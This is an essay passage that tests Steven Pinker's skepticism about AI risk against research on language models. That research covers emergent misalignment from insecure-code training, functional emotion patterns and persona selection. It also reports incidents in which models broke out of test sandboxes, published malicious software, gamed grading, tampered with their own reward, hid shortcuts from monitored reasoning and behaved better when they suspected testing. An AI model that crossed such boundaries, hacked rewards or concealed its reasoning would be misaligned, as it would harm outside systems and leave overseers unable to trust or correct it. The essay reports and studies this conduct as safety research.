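The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, answered with an imaginary AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson wanted an example that is possible in principle and that most people would call superintelligent, though he doesn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains.

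Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", and mentioned Einstein's proposal to save humanity through world government. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can only reach theories about ten bits more complex. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because a copy of Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for knowing where to look.

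Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because scientists have to wait for laboratories and clinical trials however fast they think. Aaronson had already allowed for this. But the need to wait limits mathematics and programming much less than medicine.

A month later, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognize but which don't exist and can't be gained by taking more and more steroids. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson noticed that Pinker now seemed to be saying that superintelligence was physically unachievable, where before he had seemed to say that the idea made no sense. Aaronson asked why human brains should be anywhere near the physical limit, given that they have to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. One commenter added that robots with superhuman strength already exist. Pinker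 had allowed for such machines, but he expected a separate technology for each power.

In his open letter of October 2026, Alexander argued that none of this requires a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and at some point a later model will be smarter than people. He also wrote that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in these skills. If so, many of Pinker's gadgets improve together, and his account of intelligence would offer little reassurance even if it were right. An AI that was very good at planning, programming and persuasion could also do a great deal of harm without being good at everything.

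### Long chains of reasoning

In *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, with qualified approval, another of Pinker's objections from the Hanania exchange. Pinker complained that people who fear AI add "one dubious assumption after another" until they have left all experience behind, and that each assumption multiplies our ignorance.

*The Problem* bases its case for danger on four claims: AI won't stop at the human level, it will be goal-oriented, its goals will be wrong, and this will be lethal. If each claim is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 41 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all four, one would have to be about 97 percent sure of each. This is a serious difficulty for Bensinger and colleagues, who call human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything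 like current methods.

This is less of a difficulty for Alexander, who, according to Pinker, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Four steps with a probability of two-thirds each have a combined probability of about one in five. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Hollis Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026). The estimates are certainly rough, but the case for safety also depends on several steps. Designers have to choose the right goals, training has to instill them, tests have to reveal any failure, and companies have to act on the results. If each step has a 0.9 probability of success, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will go wrong, though not every failure would be a disaster.

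### Pinker's forecasts and his present view

Pinker's confidence in safeguards depended partly on slow progress. In his 2015 essay he wrote that there was plenty of time to plan, because human-level AI was still forecast to be 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. In the 2019 chapter he called AI "nowhere near" general intelligence and said it succeeded only at problems requiring no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". In 2022 he doubted that each larger version of GPT-3 would avoid the blunders of the one before, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table when one is added to the two already there. He added that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them.

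Alexander compares several of these forecasts with what happened. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Proofs like this one and that of the Riemann hypothesis require the kind of reasoning that Pinker had said AI couldn't do. His forecast of 15 to 25 years, or 2030 to 2040, could still come true, but "plenty of time" now looks optimistic. Pinker has also overestimated AI's progress. He admitted in 2022 that he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier.

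Faster progress weakens Pinker's argument about safeguards the most, since engineers need time to find and fix faults. It also makes his account of intelligence a poor guide to what AI won't be able to do, although that account may still be right about how AI works. His objection to long chains of reasoning doesn't depend on the pace of progress, except that one claim in the chain, that AI won't stop at the human level, is now easier to believe.

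Pinker's recent statements show little change. In October 2025 he told James Marriott of *The Times* that making things up was "built into the architecture" of language models, and he was skeptical of the wilder predictions about white-collar work. In September 2026 he called most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the paperclip maximizer, and repeated that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others.

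In his November essay, Robbins made fun of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, by pointing out that 2027 was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes from it, the AI doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030. Robbins takes other dangers seriously, and in 2022 he warned of mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception. He writes that he and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

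Aaronson has moved further toward Yudkowsky's view. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained why he was "still not fully on board" with Yudkowsky's scenario. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same title, he said that since he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, the least he could do was update his views.

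## Which human traits do today's AI systems have?

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train on human writing. Pinker and Yudkowsky worked out their arguments before companies built AI this way. Neither argument allowed for the possibility that a machine could acquire human motives through such training, although a reader of Yudkowsky's blog had wondered in 2008 about minds that grow up in our culture.

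### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that at first produces gibberish. In pre-training, its developers show it part of a document and adjust the numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. They repeat this across books, news articles, computer code and web forums.

A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model that can produce such a story needs some internal representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

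After pre-training, the model can continue almost any document, including a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. In post-training, developers have it write the assistant's side of many conversations and adjust it so that the replies they prefer become more likely. They also set it tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforce the behavior that earns a high score.

This undermines the fourth step of Pinker's argument, that nothing in an AI's origin would give it a drive to dominate. Although a language model has no evolutionary history, it is trained on text written by people who do, and they wrote a great deal about rivalry and power. They also wrote about loyalty and remorse, so a model can learn kindness as well as a drive to dominate from this text, without an engineer adding either.

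### Three expectations

If Pinker's argument is right, we would expect a model to have only the wants its developers gave it. Yudkowsky made no forecast about a particular system in his 2008 argument, but he and Soares now expect training to leave an AI with strange drives that nobody intended.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue for a third possibility. In their account, a model learns during pre-training to simulate a large cast of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's motives would then be copied from real people, fictional people and fictional machines. They think it is reasonable to anthropomorphize the Assistant, as one would a character in a novel, but that anthropomorphizing the network that produces it calls for much more care.

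If they are right, empathic inference should often work on a chatbot, and dangerous behavior should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting menial work it never agreed to. They would reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who object that the machinery of resentment is missing, that a model can acquire something that does the same job by learning to write resentful characters.

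### Hostility from bad code

Striking evidence for copied motives comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly on general questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in one version of Qwen, an open model.

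Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so the faulty code alone can't explain the change. What writing such code implies about the writer also seems to matter.

Suppose a model gives the Assistant a 99 percent chance of being a decent character and a 1 percent chance of being a malicious one. Suppose also that a decent character would slip a security hole into someone's code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one 50 percent of the time. Each training example of unrequested insecure code then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. The probability of malice rises to 34 percent after one example and 96 percent after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probability would stay at 1 percent. Actual training adjusts a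 model much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues suspect that it isn't purely an update of this kind.

Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, also looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after this sort of training. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behavior by strengthening or weakening the pattern. This suggests that the extra training had brought out a kind of character the model could already write.

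Pinker had expected aggression to be hard to engineer, but these models expressed a wish to rule the world as a by-product of training on faulty code. Expressing that wish is very different from trying to carry it out. Pinker is also still right that intelligence wasn't the source, since the models were no smarter after the training.

Fiction about AI seems to be another source. Anthropic's researchers once began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing directly by varying how often the pre-training text described AI behaving badly or well. The finished assistant behaved worse with more bad examples and better with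 more good ones. If Pinker is right that storytellers projected male ambition onto machines, their portrayal may now be slightly more accurate because machines learn from the stories.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether a language model has anything that works like an emotion.

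The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This left a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

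These patterns appeared in new situations where nobody named the emotion. For instance, a message about an eviction notice after 18 months without work activated the "desperate" pattern. The researchers also varied the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, and the patterns changed as it went from safe to dangerous, though the wording was otherwise almost the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the patterns affect what the model prefers. They asked it to choose between activities from a list of 64, in every possible pairing and order, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into spreadsheets 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then strengthened an emotion pattern while the model processed half of the activities. Strengthening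 the "blissful" pattern raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after a 212-point rise and 15 percent after a 303-point drop.

The patterns also influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheated on tasks. So they don't just imitate emotional language, but affect behavior in some of the ways emotions do in people. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state in the network. The patterns followed whichever character's emotion was relevant at that point in the text.

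Goldenberg (2026) objects in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that sorting situations and shaping responses is only a fragment of what emotions do. Goldenberg adds that the neat, consistent patterns in Claude are unlike human emotions, which have variable signatures in the brain. That fits the lesson of Deep Blue, that similar output can come from different machinery. But the patterns can still be useful for prediction, since a desperate character and a desperate person may well do the same thing. The experiments also provide little evidence about dominance, because someone can be angry or afraid without wanting to rule anyone.

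### What models have done in tests

In 2018 Pinker remarked that no program had made a move toward taking over the lab. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

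All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic at first took those statements as a guide to what the model believed, and later regretted doing so. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.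 It was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate. Its findings also don't cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute that July. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake identities in that test to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

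None of these incidents amounts to taking over a lab, and nothing in Anthropic's account looks like a wish to outrank anyone. An employee who breaks into a locked office to finish a report on time damages the door as much as a burglar would, but has a different motive. The incidents do show one reason an AI might want to disable its safeguards, which was Pinker's question. A model can cross a boundary simply because the boundary seems to be in the way of its task.

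More recent models do this less. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much. Mythos 5.2 is also Anthropic's best model at cybersecurity work, so ability rose from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 while this misbehavior fell by more than nine-tenths. This is consistent with Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals and hard to reconcile with the idea that a lust for power grows with intelligence.

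However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

Google's results are similar. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, though, it tried to game its grading. A model rewarded for high scores may do this to raise its score without seeking power, much as a student who cheats on an exam wants better marks and probably doesn't want to control the school.

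### Drives that come from rewards

Anthropic tried to produce such a drive on purpose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's researchers trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating could earn a high score. All 80 came from the company's real training work, where reviewers or automated monitors had flagged the flaw.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly and willing to do harm to achieve that. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with the mechanism that set its own reward. The same model before this training didn't go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models, which is good evidence that the training caused the difference. However, the training tasks had a high concentration of flaws that the company normally tries to remove, and another language model simulated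 the outside world, so the results don't show how often an ordinary model would do these things.

Pinker's account doesn't allow for a drive like this. The engineers chose the tasks and wanted working software and honest answers, but their scoring rewarded something else, so the system's goals were not simply the ones they set. The training process resembles natural selection more than programming, since it kept whatever behavior scored well and nobody specified the motive behind it. But it selects for scores rather than survival and offspring, so there is no particular reason for it to produce a male primate's interest in rank.

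The result fits Soares's description of strange, unintended drives better than the idea of a copied personality. Yet the drive isn't very alien, since people cheat for grades and bonuses, and a model could have learned from human writing what sort of character does so. The biased reasoning in the July incidents is also ambiguous. It looks like a very human failing, and Anthropic found that it did not become more common during reward training, so it could have a human source, but the company could not identify a root cause.

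### A role or a motive?

Some people who accept all these findings still doubt that a model's human-like speech reveals what drives it. They often picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals, so it might stop in an unfamiliar situation. This view is the closest of the current ones to Yudkowsky's map of minds, on which a system could sound human and still lie far from the dot that represents humans.

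At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system and the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it. On this view, the network has no more aims than the laws of physics do, and any aims belong to the character. Marks and colleagues also describe positions in between. For example, a company might reward a model for holding users' attention, and the model might learn to switch to whichever character the user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue attention even if no single character wanted it.

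Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture is right. They expect training to reuse the characters a model already has, because that is easier than building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. But game-playing networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through rewards alone, with no human examples to copy, so any goal-directedness they have can't have come from a human character. Language models may come to resemble those networks more as companies put more effort into reward training.

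In one of their experiments, they wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a task it likes, a puzzle about dice, or one it strongly dislikes, writing a program to poison a city's water. They let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", the result that assigned the puzzle, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The bias held across 50 versions of the message, while the same model before post-training gave each side about even odds.

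The Assistant wasn't speaking in that passage, so its preferences had affected the model's predictions about someone else's coin flip. A pure simulator should have treated the coin as fair. But the model may have been writing like a novelist who gives the hero a lucky break, and Marks and colleagues don't think such results are conclusive. The model's writing outside of conversations usually looks like ordinary text prediction, with no sign of a hidden agenda.

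### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

What a model writes about its own motives is weak evidence on its own. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed dropped by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was more scrupulous.

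Experiments that change the suspected cause are more informative. Tice and colleagues changed the stories about AI in the training text, and Anthropic changed the rewards. Researchers could combine the two by training four models, with or without stories of AI takeover and with or without tasks that reward cheating. If boundary-crossing depends on the stories, that would support the copied-character account. If it depends on the rewards, with or without the stories, that would strengthen the case that training created a drive. Rewards might also cause the behavior only in models trained on stories about characters who behave that way.

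A test for a dominance drive should offer a model power that is useless for its task, such as extra access after the job is finished. A model driven to gain control for its own sake would take the access, while one that seeks power only to complete its task would leave it alone. In most tests so far, gaining power helps with the task, so either kind of model might do it.

Examining the network could also help. If the activity behind a harmful act matches the model's representation of ambitious or vengeful people, that favors a copied motive, as Wang and colleagues' results do. A failure to find a match would be harder to interpret, because researchers recognize patterns more easily when they correspond to human ideas. Their present tools would be more likely to miss any alien goal than a human one.
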